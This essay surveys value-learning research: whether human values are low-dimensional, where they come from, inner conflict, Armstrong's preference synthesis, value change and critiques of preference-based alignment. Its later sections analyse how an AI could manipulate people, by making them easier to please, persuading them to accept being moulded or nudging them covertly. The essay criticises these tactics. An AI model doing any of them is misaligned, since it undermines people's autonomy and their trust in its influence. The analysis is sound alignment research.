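*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* cites studies of language models and people's preferences between the models' answers as evidence that human values have few dimensions. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* ranked 2,048 directions in a model's internal representation by how much of the variation in preferences each accounted for. Of the top 100 directions, most of those that predicted preferences well ranked above fortieth. *Alignment is Localized* found that four components could reproduce nearly all the effect of training a model on preferences, although they accounted for only about 15% of the total variation.

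These results are suggestive, but they concern a narrow kind of preference. People comparing chatbot answers may care mostly about accuracy, politeness and readability, which a few dimensions would cover whatever else those people value. The post also treats inconsistency as a sign of compression, because a system that reduces many concerns to a few signals will lose information. But complicated values could produce inconsistent choices too, so inconsistency doesn't distinguish compressed values from complicated ones. As one commenter observed, values could also be simple and perfectly coherent.

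Another commenter added evidence from emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to write bad code also starts to give false medical advice and praise Hitler. Researchers often find that one or a few directions in the model's internal activity control all of these behaviors. The commenter inferred that a model's understanding of morality occupies an extremely small space.

A third commenter replied that a model probably also has a single direction for "elephant", but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending it one number. The number is informative only to a system that already has a concept of elephants, and the same is true of a direction that represents goodness. The defender of the argument accepted this and suggested that the real description of goodness is in the model's weights, which link that direction to everything else the model has learned. Some of these models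 have only 8 billion weights, which also store much other knowledge, so a decent approximation of goodness must fit into 8 gigabytes or less.

That limit is real but very loose, since 8 gigabytes could hold several thousand long books. The exchange is more useful for separating two meanings of "simple". Values can have few dimensions, so that a handful of numbers records how much a person cares about each one, and still take an enormous amount of information to describe. A small $k$ helps a lot if the learner already shares the person's concepts, because it then has only the numbers to learn. Otherwise it must learn the concepts first, which the formula does not account for. The evidence that people and machines share concepts is weakest for abstract ideas such as fairness.

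The post does propose a direct test, which is to ask people to compare pairs of options that bear on their values and measure how well their answers so far predict the next ones. According to the post, if there are about ten dimensions, the accuracy of these predictions should level off after around 150 comparisons. The test would be informative about differences between people in the same culture, but less so about values they all share, because a question that everyone answers the same way reveals no variation.

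### Where basic values might come from

A learner that knew the source of basic values would not have to discover them one by one. Several accounts of that source lead to different predictions about new cases. Marta, for example, grew up with food rationing and still can't bring herself to throw bread away, though she now has plenty. An AI that runs her household has to decide whether she would also want it to keep old rice, worn-out coats or leftover paint.

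Sotala takes his definition of values from reinforcement learning, which distinguishes reward from value. Reward is what the brain registers in the moment, such as pleasure at eating. The value of a situation is the reward it can be expected to lead to. An animal that learns this way benefits from grouping situations that lead to similar rewards, even if they look different. Sotala notes that a program trained on the video game Space Invaders formed similar internal representations of screens that looked different but were equally promising. He suggests that human values are concepts of this kind, each covering situations in which a person has received rewards, and that the brain records a concept's value at least partly as a positive or negative feeling attached to it.

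On this account, a value can become independent of the reward that created it. Sotala calls a value intrinsic if people would still hold it after the original reward stopped, and instrumental if it would then fade. Marta has had plenty of bread for decades and still saves it, so saving bread appears to be an intrinsic value for her. De Font-Reaulx's formula could accommodate this only by giving saved bread a positive $r$, without explaining where that $r$ came from. Feelings can also spread along chains of events. A man who is afraid of snakes may avoid zoos, then become anxious about invitations that might lead to a zoo, and then about situations where someone might invite him. Each step follows from the one before, but he would be unlikely to endorse the last one.

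Sotala proposes that an AI should first map a person's sources of reward and then the feelings attached to that person's concepts. It could then judge an unfamiliar scenario by estimating how rewarding the person would find living in it. The innate sources of reward go beyond food and pain. In a simulation he cites, by Satinder Singh and colleagues, creatures could do nothing to improve their evolutionary fitness until the second half of their lives. The best reward system for them made simple skills enjoyable during childhood, and a similar system may be why people value play and curiosity for their own sake. A few innate rules can also produce emotions in endless new situations. If sadness is a response to permanently losing something valued, a person could feel it after losing a first love, and so could a man who had hoped to clone himself and found that he had missed his chance. Sotala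 admits that his framework isn't yet specific enough to make new predictions.

Shard theory puts more emphasis on each person's history of rewards. Quintin Pope, whom AXRP interviewed as one of the theory's leading researchers, studies what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime. In this theory, a reward strengthens the thoughts and actions that led to it, making them more likely in similar circumstances. Over the years this produces many separate influences on a person's decisions, called shards, each active in the circumstances that formed it. Marta would have a shard that reacts to bread in a kitchen. It might not affect her decisions about coats or paint, so a learner would need to know when it formed to predict where it applies.

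Beren Millidge traces human values to both innate drives and concepts that people learn from their culture. He thinks innate rewards shape behaviour strongly when people lack food, water or shelter. In rich countries these needs are usually met, so the rewards give little guidance, and people rely on what they think they should do. They have learned what "should" means mainly from language, by predicting what they hear and read, much as a language model does. The brain then attaches good or bad feelings to these concepts, and the feelings spread to other concepts that people often encounter alongside them. He uses this to explain why political opinions come in bundles. Someone who likes one policy and keeps hearing it mentioned with another will tend to start liking the second too, even if the two are unrelated.

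This gives a learner a different way from de Font-Reaulx's to extend values to new cases. The learner would predict that Marta hates wasting anything she thinks of as waste, because the bad feeling is attached to the concept. Her reasons for saving bread would matter less than the words that "waste" usually appears with in her language. Millidge takes a similar view of shards. He thinks the important ones are habits of thought, and that shard theory puts too much weight on behaviour. His account explains propaganda well, but this is a problem for an AI that relies on it, because the AI would predict values people acquired through mere repetition as readily as values they hold for good reasons.

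*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* traces human values further back, to evolution, and defines them as the evolved adaptations that humans, as a social species, have about outcomes. They include a liking for flowers, seashores and temperatures around 24°C, and a sense of fairness that helps unrelated people to live together. These adaptations do not rank every outcome. They clearly settle whether an AI should kill everyone, but are much less clear about how a society should balance individual freedom against cohesion, and settle almost nothing about the moons of Jupiter. Many utility functions are compatible with them, so this definition rules out some targets but does not select one.

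An evolutionary theory could also identify errors. People like sugar and fat because both were scarce when the liking evolved, and now that both are plentiful, the liking gives people diabetes. But an AI could know this and still not know whether to respect the liking. The proposal relies here on indirect normativity, which means asking what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Much of evolutionary psychology, according to the proposal, currently consists of plausible guesses. A critic in the comments added that evolution gave people ambition and a drive to dominate, which nobody should want in a powerful AI. The reply was that the definition covers only what the great majority of people share. That restriction makes the definition safer, but it also leaves out most of what an AI would need to know about Marta, because evolution can explain why she likes bread but not why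 she can't throw out a stale loaf.

### Whether a simple source gives simple values

One commenter on the evolutionary proposal says that a description of human values fits into the genome, which they put at about 4 gigabytes. The figure could be lower, since three billion letters at two bits each take up less than one gigabyte. Someone asked about *The Big Picture of Alignment (Talk Part 1)* whether a stronger version of this argument contradicts the thesis that human values are complex. In this version, the parts of human values that people can't learn from their surroundings amount to at most a few hundred components, each about as complex as a crude face detector.

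It needn't, because the argument covers only what people don't learn. One commenter on the low-dimensionality argument pointed out that an AI with a simple training objective can acquire complicated values from complicated data, and that a brain can do the same. If $K$ is the length of the shortest program that produces something, then roughly

$$K(\text{adult values}) \;\le\; K(\text{innate source}) + K(\text{experience}).$$

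A small genome limits only the first term on the right. A lifetime of experience takes far more information to describe, so the total can be large even if the innate source is simple. The same commenter conceded that the second term would also shrink with unlimited computing power, because simple physical laws ultimately produced everyone's experience. But no real learner could perform that calculation.

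The inequality allows adult values to be complicated, but it doesn't show that they are. They may be simpler than it allows, because brains favour simple patterns when they learn and have to store a great deal besides values. Still, Sotala's examples from Haidt's work suggest that experience adds a lot. A temple in Orissa, India, is divided into zones of increasing purity. Foreigners and dogs may go near the entrance, worshippers who have bathed may enter the courtyard, and only the Brahmin priest may enter the inner sanctum. Children who spend years observing rules like these come to see ideas of sacredness as self-evident. A child with the same innate equipment who grew up elsewhere might never think of a courtyard as pure. Some evidence also suggests that people permanently absorb the norms of the culture around them between the ages of about 9 and 15.

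A compact source therefore helps a learner only if the learner also has access to the experience that shaped the person. This may not be a serious obstacle for values that a whole culture shares, because people write about them constantly and language models learn from that writing. Private history is harder to obtain. An AI could not infer from a complete account of human drives that Marta saves bread. It might guess this after reading memoirs about rationing, but it would probably have to ask her to find out about the coats and the paint.

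## Values that conflict within a person and change over time

If an AI asks Marta what to do with her old coats while she is clearing out a cupboard, she may tell it to throw them away. If it asks after she has been talking to her sister about the rationing years, she may want to keep them all. In ten years she may not care either way. Value learning usually assumes that a person has one set of values behind such answers, and that those values stay stable long enough for a learner to find them. If that is false, somebody has to decide which of her answers the AI should act on.

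### A mind made of parts

In late 2018 Jan Kulveit published his best guess at how human motivation works, *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment*, warning that he had no formal training in neuroscience. His model starts from predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts what the senses will report and passes on only the errors. Active inference extends this to action. When a prediction is wrong, the brain can either correct the prediction or change the world to match it. In the AXRP episode *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, he gives the example of predicting that he will be holding a cup of tea in a few seconds. His hand is empty, so he can remove the error by picking up the cup.

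A brain that only reduced such errors would seek out predictable surroundings and might never look for food. Kulveit guesses that evolution added many parts, each tracking one variable and predicting a desirable state for it, such as a full stomach or high social status. When reality falls short of the prediction, the part signals an error and the person feels a need to act. Some parts are small, but tracking status takes a lot of computation. The parts respond to abstract variables deep inside the brain's model of the world, and they compete to control what the person does.

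If this is roughly right, a learner will struggle to separate what people believe from what they want. Kulveit describes someone who strongly expects to fail and suffer, and who acts in ways that bring failure about because this makes the prediction come true. A learner that watched him might mistake his expectation for a desire.

A utility function may also describe the parts of a mind better than the whole mind. Kulveit compares a mind to two players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Each player has clear preferences, but the sequence of joint results (both betray, then only one does, and so on) doesn't look like the choices of a single agent with sensible preferences.

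Voting shows the same thing more simply. Suppose that three parts of a man's mind, concerned with company, comfort and status, rank three ways to spend an evening:

| Part | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Party | Film at home | Night class |
| Comfort | Film at home | Night class | Party |
| Status | Night class | Party | Film at home |

If any two parts can overrule the third, he will choose the party over the film, the film over the class, and the class over the party. Each part has a utility function, but his overall preferences are circular, so no utility function can represent them.

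Kulveit thinks people behave more consistently when one part is in control, or when the parts manage to bargain. Someone may trade shares for money at steady rates, but trade money, free time and friendship at rates that vary wildly from week to week. The parts also agree on a lot, including that it is better not to die a horrible death. Inner conflict is therefore a smaller obstacle to avoiding catastrophes than to running someone's life well.

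### Which part or process to aim at

A hypothetical man, Leo, smokes twenty cigarettes a day, craves the next one, and tells his doctor that he wants to stop. Kulveit describes four things an AI could align itself with, and how the AI would treat Leo depends on which one it aligns with.

| Target | What Leo's assistant would do | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| What he would approve of, without asking him | Predict his reaction to a new packet and act on it | Only the winner of his inner conflict counts, and the AI gains by manipulating his approval |
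| What he answers when asked | Ask him, then act | A question about his lungs and a question about his bad day bring out different parts of him |
| The whole system, including how its parts settle conflicts | Train a model on a lot of human data to predict what he would want | In a more powerful model, some parts may grow faster than others and change the settlement |
| Trying to do what Leo wants, with the details left to the AI | Work out what "wants" means in his case | Several answers may be equally self-consistent |

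Approval and questioning can merge in practice, because an AI that learns from Leo's reactions can act to provoke them. Another worry is that a very detailed model of the whole system might itself be able to suffer.

Kulveit also objects to proposals that deal only with the conscious, narrating part of the mind. He thinks this part spends much of its effort tracking social rules and justifying behaviour to others, so the values it states may mostly be those of the surrounding society. Much of what people want may be to have preferences compatible with their friends', which they work out by imagining their friends. If so, watching one person would be a poor way to learn her values, and watching five people who know one another well might work better.

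Kulveit therefore proposes research on inverse game theory, which would infer the aims of several interacting agents from the results of their interaction. Another of the projects he proposes is to build simple systems out of competing parts and put them under pressure to become consistent. He suspects that one part might take control and wipe out the others. David Manheim replied that the proposals were too vague for anyone to carry out as written, and Kulveit said he preferred to try them privately before publishing details. Kulveit also makes a non-technical suggestion, that people should reduce their inner conflicts, because it would be safer to align an AI with someone who has fewer of them.

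Kulveit and rosehadshar (2023), in *The self-unalignment problem*, make the general point that alignment is a relation between two systems, so its definition depends on the human as well as the AI. "What Leo wants" could mean what each part of him wants, whatever he settles on when those parts conflict, or a settlement that no part could improve on except at another part's expense. For any such definition, they ask whether a person would count as aligned with himself. If an assistant is misaligned when it buys cigarettes for Leo, who wants to quit, then Leo is also misaligned when he buys them himself. They find that under most existing definitions, people either fail this test or it is unclear whether they pass.

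*The self-unalignment problem* shows that many definitions are unfinished, but a definition can fail the test without being wrong. Leo may well want an assistant that serves his interests better than he does.

### Whether the predictive brain adds a new problem

One commenter on Kulveit's model accepted that people's values are hard to infer but denied that predictive processing made it any harder. In ordinary decision theory, the same choices can already fit different combinations of beliefs and utilities, a result known as the Jeffrey–Bolker rotation. Some versions of active inference also reproduce expected utility maximisation exactly, so the theory does not by itself predict that people will pursue their goals badly. The commenter also thought the theory gave too little weight to curiosity. An agent that disliked surprises would gradually remove everything new from its life, whereas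 learning programs usually do better with an extra reward for novelty.

The commenter suggested an experiment to settle part of this. Researchers would reward an animal for raising its paw as high as possible while giving it false feedback that the paw was lower than it was, then correct the feedback. If the animal mainly wants its predictions to come true, it should lower its paw to where it had believed the paw was before raising it again. But an animal that wanted the reward might also relax and lower its paw on learning that it was doing well, so the result would be hard to interpret.

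Kulveit replied by giving separate probabilities for the pieces of his model: 95% for predictive processing as an account of perception, 60% for active inference as a basic design of the mind, and 80% for the existence of competing parts within the mind. The objection therefore succeeds against his argument from active inference but not against his conclusion that the mind has competing parts, since he is more confident in the parts than in active inference. His support for the parts comes from psychotherapy, meditation and cases where people seem to work against themselves, which is suggestive but weaker than experimental evidence.

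The commenter would even have welcomed a mind made of many agents, each with its own utility function. The commenter thinks aligning an AI with such a collection is "not too hard", as long as somebody can find a fair way to divide things between the agents.

### Armstrong's rule for combining the pieces

Stuart Armstrong's 2019 research agenda, which he discusses in the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), proposes a way to turn anybody's contradictory preferences into a single utility function. He had argued that value learning needs a theory of values, and the agenda was his attempt to supply one. The theory is structural, so it would give a bigot a bigoted utility function. Armstrong gave the agenda a 10% or better chance of leading to a safe AI.

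Armstrong starts from what he calls partial preferences, which are comparisons inside a person's mental models, each weighted by how strongly the person holds it. For example, a woman who is going to see a film would rather go with a friend. Her mental model contains the film, herself and the friend, and leaves out nearly everything else. This definition is one of the normative assumptions that he and Mindermann called for. Their theorem doesn't rule it out, because the theorem covers only behaviour.

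People have never formed preferences about most things, so the learner has to ask, and its questions can create the preferences they are meant to measure. In an earlier post, *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, Armstrong imagines someone who has never thought about liposuction. She will oppose it if the description begins "lazy people can cheat by..." and approve of it if the description begins "efficient people can optimise by...". He therefore relies on short hypothetical questions that stay close to the person's ordinary life and gives less weight to answers about extreme situations.

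He considers these gaps a harder problem than contradiction or change. Suppose a country elects a dubious leader who starts behaving like an autocrat. People believe they should resist tyranny but put up with democratic setbacks until the next election. This situation has features of both, and people have no existing preference about it for a learner to find.

The learner then groups similar partial preferences and extends each group to every possible situation. A fear of being mugged in one alley might become a general dislike of violence and theft. Wei Dai doubted that standard machine learning could do this. For example, he values positive conscious experiences but cannot tell whether an arbitrary physical system is having one. Armstrong agreed that machine learning could not do this yet, but said the difficulty belonged to an earlier step, connecting the symbols in a person's head to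 things in the world. That step is the pointers problem, so the synthesis depends on solving it.

Finally, the learner by default multiplies preferences about the world, such as wanting the economy to grow, by their weights and adds them up. Armstrong thinks preferences about one's own identity, such as wanting to believe only the truth, are more fragile. He suggests combining these with a smooth minimum, which stays close to the lowest score, so that a person never loses too much of any one of them.

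The choice between these rules can reverse a decision. Suppose Nadia has two job offers, and the learner has scored each for research and for friendship:

| Job | Research | Friendship | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abroad | 9 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| At home | 5 | 4 | 9 | 4 |

The learner's choice depends on how her values are described, and her scores don't show which description is right. If she cares about the amount of research done in the world and the amount of company her friends have, the learner adds the scores and sends her abroad. If she cares about being a good scientist and a good friend, it judges each option by its lower score and keeps her at home.

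The choice also depends on the scales. If the learner halves all the research scores, the sums become 5.5 for going abroad and 6.5 for staying at home, so adding now favours staying at home. If it instead moves the zero of the friendship scale down five points, the friendship scores become 6 and 9, and the minimum now favours going abroad (6 against 5). A learner therefore needs a defensible unit for each of Nadia's values when it adds, and also a defensible zero when it takes the minimum.

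Armstrong hopes that such choices won't matter much, because a powerful AI would have enough resources to satisfy many preferences at once. If it could offer Nadia the research of the job abroad and the friendships of the job at home, that option would score 9 and 4. It would have the highest sum and tie for the highest minimum, so it would do at least as well as any other option under either rule. His hope is plausible for things that money can buy, but extra resources help less when the options exclude each other, as having a child and remaining childless do. Armstrong also suspected, when he worked through an invented agent in *Full toy model for preference learning*, that there was a cleaner way to combine partial preferences than the one in his agenda.

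Armstrong wants to end up with a utility function because it is stable. An agent with inconsistent preferences keeps losing things it values, which puts it under pressure to become consistent, and he would rather start from an adequate utility function than let people's preferences drift towards an unknown one. But he rejects reflective equilibrium, in which a person revises her preferences until they agree with one another and with her views about them. Someone who cared about almost nothing could reach that state easily, and he fears that people who aimed for it would discard much of what they value to make their preferences consistent.

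### The smoker who calls his craving an addiction

Leo does more than want two incompatible things. He also has a view about one of them, because he thinks of his craving as an addiction and wants other people to treat it as one. This is a meta-preference, and Armstrong uses meta-preferences to change the weights of the preferences they are about. In the earlier post, the adjusted weight of a value $v$ is

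$$w'(v) = \max\Big(0,\; w(v) + \sum_{u} w'(u)\,e_u(v)\Big).$$

Here $w(v)$ is the original weight, the sum covers the values $u$ that the learner has already processed, and $e_u(v)$ is positive if $u$ endorses $v$ and negative if $u$ rejects it.

Suppose the learner gives Leo's craving a weight of 0.8, his health 0.4, and his wish to have the craving treated as an addiction 0.6, with $e = -1$ towards the craving. If the assistant ignored the wish, it would buy him cigarettes, because the craving outweighs his health. If it applies the wish first, the craving's weight falls to 0.2, below that of his health, and the assistant helps him quit.

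The earlier post, however, averages over every order in which the learner could process the values, to avoid problems with values that refer to one another in a circle. In half of those orders, the craving comes before the wish and keeps its full 0.8. The average is 0.5, so Leo gets his cigarettes. Armstrong's later agenda ranks meta-preferences above the preferences they concern, which would restore the 0.2. A technical detail of the synthesis therefore changes the result, even though Leo himself is the same.

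Weights in the formula never fall below zero. If Leo's wish had a weight of 1, the AI would ignore his craving, but it would not start treating smoking as bad in itself. Armstrong makes a similar point about a man who says he isn't worried about his body weight. The man has stopped caring about being slim, which doesn't mean he wants to be fat.

Most people would side with Leo's meta-preference. But a woman who loves dancing, and who grew up in a church that taught her it was sinful, might want her love of dancing treated as a temptation. Her case has the same structure as Leo's, yet if Kulveit is right about the narrating part of the mind, her wish may come mostly from other people's rules. Armstrong doesn't let meta-preferences win automatically. A vague desire to live up to some standard need not overrule a strong love for a particular person. That seems sensible, but the outcome again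 depends on weights, and nobody has a method of measuring a craving and a principle on the same scale.

### Values that move while the learner is watching

Armstrong's utility function describes a person at one moment or over a short period. Ammann (2023), in *Premise one*, argues that a realistic account of human values must treat them as malleable. People's values develop over their lives, and at any time some of them are uncertain or unfinished. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* adds that some changes in values are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems increasingly affect which changes occur. An AI can therefore go wrong by changing people illegitimately or by stopping them from changing when they should be free to. A system that permanently enforced the utility function Leo had at twenty would make the second mistake. Armstrong recognises that many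 people see moral growth as part of who they are, and leaves it as an open problem.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) collects evidence from psychology and economics that preferences change. Adolescents care more about novelty and the approval of their peers, and older people care more about close relationships. After choosing between two things, people often value the chosen one more, especially if they had no strong preference beforehand. The wording of a question can also affect the preference people express, since they favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate.

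Software already changes people in some of these ways. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changing what users saw shifted the emotions they expressed. In another experiment, people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 American election became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. Recommender systems also make people's choices more alike over time, without making them more satisfied overall. A value learner watching those people would take their choices as evidence of what they had wanted all along.

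To represent this, Kanwal and Tran treat a person's preferences as part of the situation the AI acts on:

$$(x_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1}, b_{t+1}) \sim P(\,\cdot \mid x_t, \theta_t, b_t, a_t, m_t).$$

At time $t$, $x_t$ is the state of the world, $\theta_t$ the person's preferences and $b_t$ her beliefs. The AI takes action $a_t$, and $m_t$ is how it presents information and options. All of these affect her next preferences, $\theta_{t+1}$. An AI rewarded according to $\theta_{t+1}$ can therefore score well by improving her life or by making her easier to please.

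Kanwal and Tran build on work by Micah Carroll and colleagues, who studied reward functions that change and that an AI can influence. According to Kanwal and Tran, Carroll's group showed that existing methods each implicitly favour a person's preferences at one particular time. Inverse reinforcement learning favours the preferences people had when they demonstrated what they wanted. Training on human feedback favours their judgements after they have used the system, and a recommender favours whatever engages them now.

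Carroll and colleagues also considered a cautious rule that allows an AI to follow a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing under all of the person's reward functions. Suppose Leo, while addicted, rates a course of treatment at −2 compared with being left alone, but would rate it at +8 once he had recovered. The rule forbids the treatment, and it also forbids secretly giving a contentment pill to a man who hates his job, which he would rate at −10 beforehand and +10 afterwards. Doing nothing always satisfies the rule, so an AI that followed it would often do nothing.

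### What makes influence manipulation

Kanwal and Tran want the AI to improve people's lives, within limits on how it changes them. They propose five limits:

- It should not set people's short-term wants against their longer-term values.
- People should endorse the result when they look back on it.
- Their preferences should not move too far or too fast compared with some baseline.
- Their factual errors should not grow.
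- When the AI is unsure what they want, it should preserve their options.

Kanwal and Tran call these limits meta-preferences, but the designer sets them, whereas Leo's wish about his craving is his own.

The limits do a poor job of separating Leo's treatment from the pill. Both men are glad afterwards, both have less inner conflict than before, and neither needs to believe anything false. The limit on change is

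$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big) \le B,$$

where $d$ measures the distance between the preferences expected under the AI's policy $\pi$ and those expected under a baseline policy $\pi_0$, and $B$ is the permitted total. If treatment lowers Leo's liking for cigarettes by 0.7 and the pill raises the other man's liking for his job by 0.7, over the same period and against a baseline of no intervention, any $B$ that rules out the pill also rules out the treatment. Preserving options might favour the treatment, since addiction narrows a person's choices, but a pill that wore off whenever its owner wished would pass too. Kanwal and Tran accept that comparing people with how they would have been without any intervention is unsuitable for addiction.

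The two cases differ because Leo asked for his craving to change, while the other man had said he would never take the pill. Whether an influence is manipulation depends partly on how the person wants to be influenced, and other definitions of manipulation have to account for this too. Defining it as deception leaves out an advertiser who manipulates Leo with a true statement at his weakest moment. Defining it as any influence that bypasses his reasoning would include a nicotine patch, which he wants. An AI that knows only Leo's preferences about cigarettes therefore can't tell whether an influence is manipulation.

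An AI could still manipulate the meta-preference first. It might spend a month persuading Leo that he wants to be moulded, then mould him with his consent. Armstrong tries to prevent this by counting only those futures in which a person's values develop naturally, without undue influence from the AI. But a designer who could define "undue" would already have a definition of manipulation. Armstrong says the exact definition of these futures is vital and that he has not yet established it.

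A designer could stop the regress with a crude rule, such as relying on the wishes Leo expressed before he first used the system. The system would then hold Leo to those wishes even if he later changed his mind for good reasons. The rule also couldn't be applied to a child who has had an AI tutor since she was three, because she has no earlier wishes to rely on.

Armstrong noticed that if an AI told people what they really preferred, many would reject its answer just because it came from a machine. He suggested that if the answer were safe, people might want the AI to nudge them subtly towards accepting it. A commenter objected that anyone who discovered this would trust the AI less and rebel more. The commenter is right. Not wanting a machine to decide what one wants is also a meta-preference, so a synthesis of someone's preferences that has to override it secretly has left out something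 they care about.

### Whether something deeper stays fixed

Some people would reply that Leo's values never really change, and that only his opinions about them change as he discovers what he valued all along. One version of this view is Wentworth and Lorell's idea that rewards are evidence about a person's values. Kulveit's account of active inference suggests another. He describes the brain's prediction of a healthy body temperature as fixed by evolution, so a person who gets cold can't learn to expect being cold and has to warm up. Over the years, people who live in cold places learn to expect to be wearing a sweater outdoors, and this expectation works like a goal. If one of them moved to the tropics, the goal would disappear, but the underlying fixed prediction would remain.

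This may well be right about warmth, but how much the fixed values determine also matters for value learning. Kulveit thinks DNA has room to specify that an animal should look for food and perhaps for status, but not which career a person should take. If Leo's fixed values are that general, they are equally compatible with his smoking to be accepted by his friends and his quitting to please his wife. If they are detailed enough to determine whether he should smoke, a learner would only have to find them once. Manipulating him would then largely mean giving him false beliefs about himself, and his meta-preferences would matter much less.

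A commenter on Ammann's post suggested settling the matter by polling people at various ages. But both sides expect people's answers to change, so it would be more revealing to compare people who had the same experiences in different orders. Suppose two sisters with similar values both live abroad and both have a child, but in opposite orders. If each is only gathering evidence about values she already has, and weighs it properly, the order should make no difference in the end. If experience creates values, having a child first may change how living abroad affects a sister's values, so the two could end up wanting different things. Forgetting or weighing evidence badly could also produce a difference, so researchers would need to check that it persisted after both sisters had thought carefully about all their experiences.

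Another test would be to estimate people's deeper values at thirty, measure their beliefs and circumstances at fifty, and see whether a model with fixed values predicts their later choices better than one that lets values drift. Researchers would have to measure the beliefs separately from the choices, because otherwise they could explain away any failure of the fixed-values model by supposing that beliefs had changed.

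Conflict between values may help to predict change. *Value incoherence precedes value change* (Scholz-Kuhn, Elizarov and colleagues, 2025) tested the theory that people change when their values fit together badly. If the pattern in the title holds, an AI that runs Marta's household could use it. When she is torn about the coats, the AI should ask her again next year before it throws any away. The pattern wouldn't decide between the two views, because a person whose values clash might be correcting a mistaken picture of herself or becoming somebody new.

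## Whether human values are preferences at all

An AI that asked Marta about her coats every year would record each answer as a ranking of keeping them against throwing them away. Some critics think rankings are the wrong form for human values, however often the AI asks. They think people produce rankings by applying their values to particular options, so a learner that stores only the rankings misses the values.

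### Four assumptions about preferences

Tan Zhi-Xuan and three colleagues make this case in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They call an approach to alignment "preferentist" if it treats preferences as basic, and they divide it into four assumptions:

| Assumption | Main objections | Proposed alternative |
|---|---|---|
| People roughly maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent | People err in regular ways, leave some options unranked, and build their preferences out of reasons | Model the reasons and how people weigh them |
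| Rational agents maximise expected utility, so designers should build and analyse AI on that basis | Rationality does not require a complete ranking, and the theory doesn't explain which preferences are worth having | AI that ranks outcomes only within a task and can reason about norms |
| An AI is aligned with a person if it satisfies her preferences | Preferences change, and they depend on context and on other people | Meet the standard of a good assistant |
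| An AI is aligned with many people if it satisfies their combined preferences | People's preferences may share no common scale, and no developer has an incentive to build an impartial system | Meet norms that the people affected negotiate for each kind of AI |

The first assumption matters most for value learning, because if it is false, the learner is trying to learn the wrong thing. Part of the problem is specific to reward functions, which score each moment separately and add up the scores. Suppose Tom hands Ana £20. Whether he is keeping a promise depends on what he said last week, which a description of the present moment may leave out. A designer can add "promised" to the description, but only if she knows in advance which parts of the past matter.

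### How common the assumptions are

Smart and colleagues reviewed 94 alignment papers and found that 79% neither define nor describe values, 82% use preferences in place of values, and 87% use some form of utility maximisation. They collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite four highly cited papers on training models with human feedback, and kept 94 in which value alignment was a central concern. Two annotators read each one and answered 13 questions about it, such as whether it treats values as measurable.

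These two figures partly reflect how Smart and colleagues chose the sample, since a paper that cites the founding work on preference training is likely to use preferences. The annotators also disagreed a good deal. Smart and colleagues report overall agreement of around 85%, but the rates they list for individual questions average about 70%. The annotators agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defines value, with a kappa of 0.22, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed more on whether a paper bases values on preferences or on principles (86%, kappa 0.47), so the 82% is more reliable than the 79%. They agreed only 51% of the time on whether a paper treats values as fixed, so the reported 53% is close to meaningless.

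Researchers sometimes leave values undefined on purpose. In one of the four starting papers, Long Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned GPT-3 with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, rather than with any broader notion of human values. Substituting preferences for values is a problem only if it loses something important.

### Two careers and a small pay rise

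Two options are incommensurable for someone if they are good in such different ways that she neither prefers one nor considers them equally good. Philosophers test for this by slightly improving one option. Suppose Priya could train as a midwife or as a structural engineer, either job would pay £40,000, and she has no preference. If she considered the two equally good, she would prefer midwifery once it paid £500 more. But she still has no preference, even though she would rather be a midwife on £40,500 than on £40,000.

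No utility function fits her answers. If $u(\text{midwife}) = u(\text{engineer})$ and $u(\text{midwife} + £500) > u(\text{midwife})$, then $u(\text{midwife} + £500) > u(\text{engineer})$, which would mean she prefers the better-paid midwifery job to engineering.

Feedback training has the same difficulty, because raters usually have to pick a winner. Suppose many people in Priya's position choose midwifery over engineering half the time, and a better-paid midwifery job over the ordinary one 95% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the two careers equal scores and the better-paid job a score about 2.9 points higher, so it predicts that 95% will choose that job over engineering. If the real figure is closer to 50%, the learner must misjudge either how much the extra pay matters or how the two careers compare.

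The test is not conclusive, because Priya may have an exact ranking that she doesn't know yet, as Wentworth and Lorell's account of values would allow. If her estimate of how much she would enjoy each career could be out by £10,000 a year, £500 is too little to settle the matter. A year spent trying both jobs should reveal such a ranking. If she has done that and £500 still makes no difference, incommensurability becomes the better explanation. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites two experimental papers as evidence that some people's preferences are incomplete. An assistant can help Priya discover a hidden ranking, but if there isn't one, an assistant that picks a career for her is making the decision itself.

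Gaps of this kind seem to leave people open to exploitation, which was Armstrong's reason for wanting a consistent utility function. Suppose Priya holds an offer of the better-paid midwifery job. She swaps it for the engineering job, since she doesn't prefer either, and then swaps that for the ordinary midwifery job for the same reason. She has lost £500 a year without making a trade she objected to. Decision theorists call this a money pump. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a defence by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which is never to accept an option worse than one already turned down. Priya would then refuse the second swap. The rule requires her to remember her earlier options but not to rank the two careers. An AI acting for her could follow the same rule, so it would not have to invent a ranking to protect her from bad trades.

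### Reasons behind a ranking

Calling a man cruel describes him as someone who makes others suffer and doesn't mind, and it also condemns him. Philosophers call concepts that both describe and judge "thick", and call concepts like "good" and "better" "thin" because they judge without describing much. "Preference" is also a thin concept, since it means only that one option was ranked above another.

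Priya would describe midwifery as caring and engineering as ingenious. These words help explain why £500 doesn't settle her choice, because it makes neither job more caring or more ingenious. They also help a learner predict how she will respond to new cases. If a hospital offers her a midwifery post that is mostly paperwork, a learner can predict that she will lose interest from what attracts her to midwifery, but not from her ranking of the original jobs alone.

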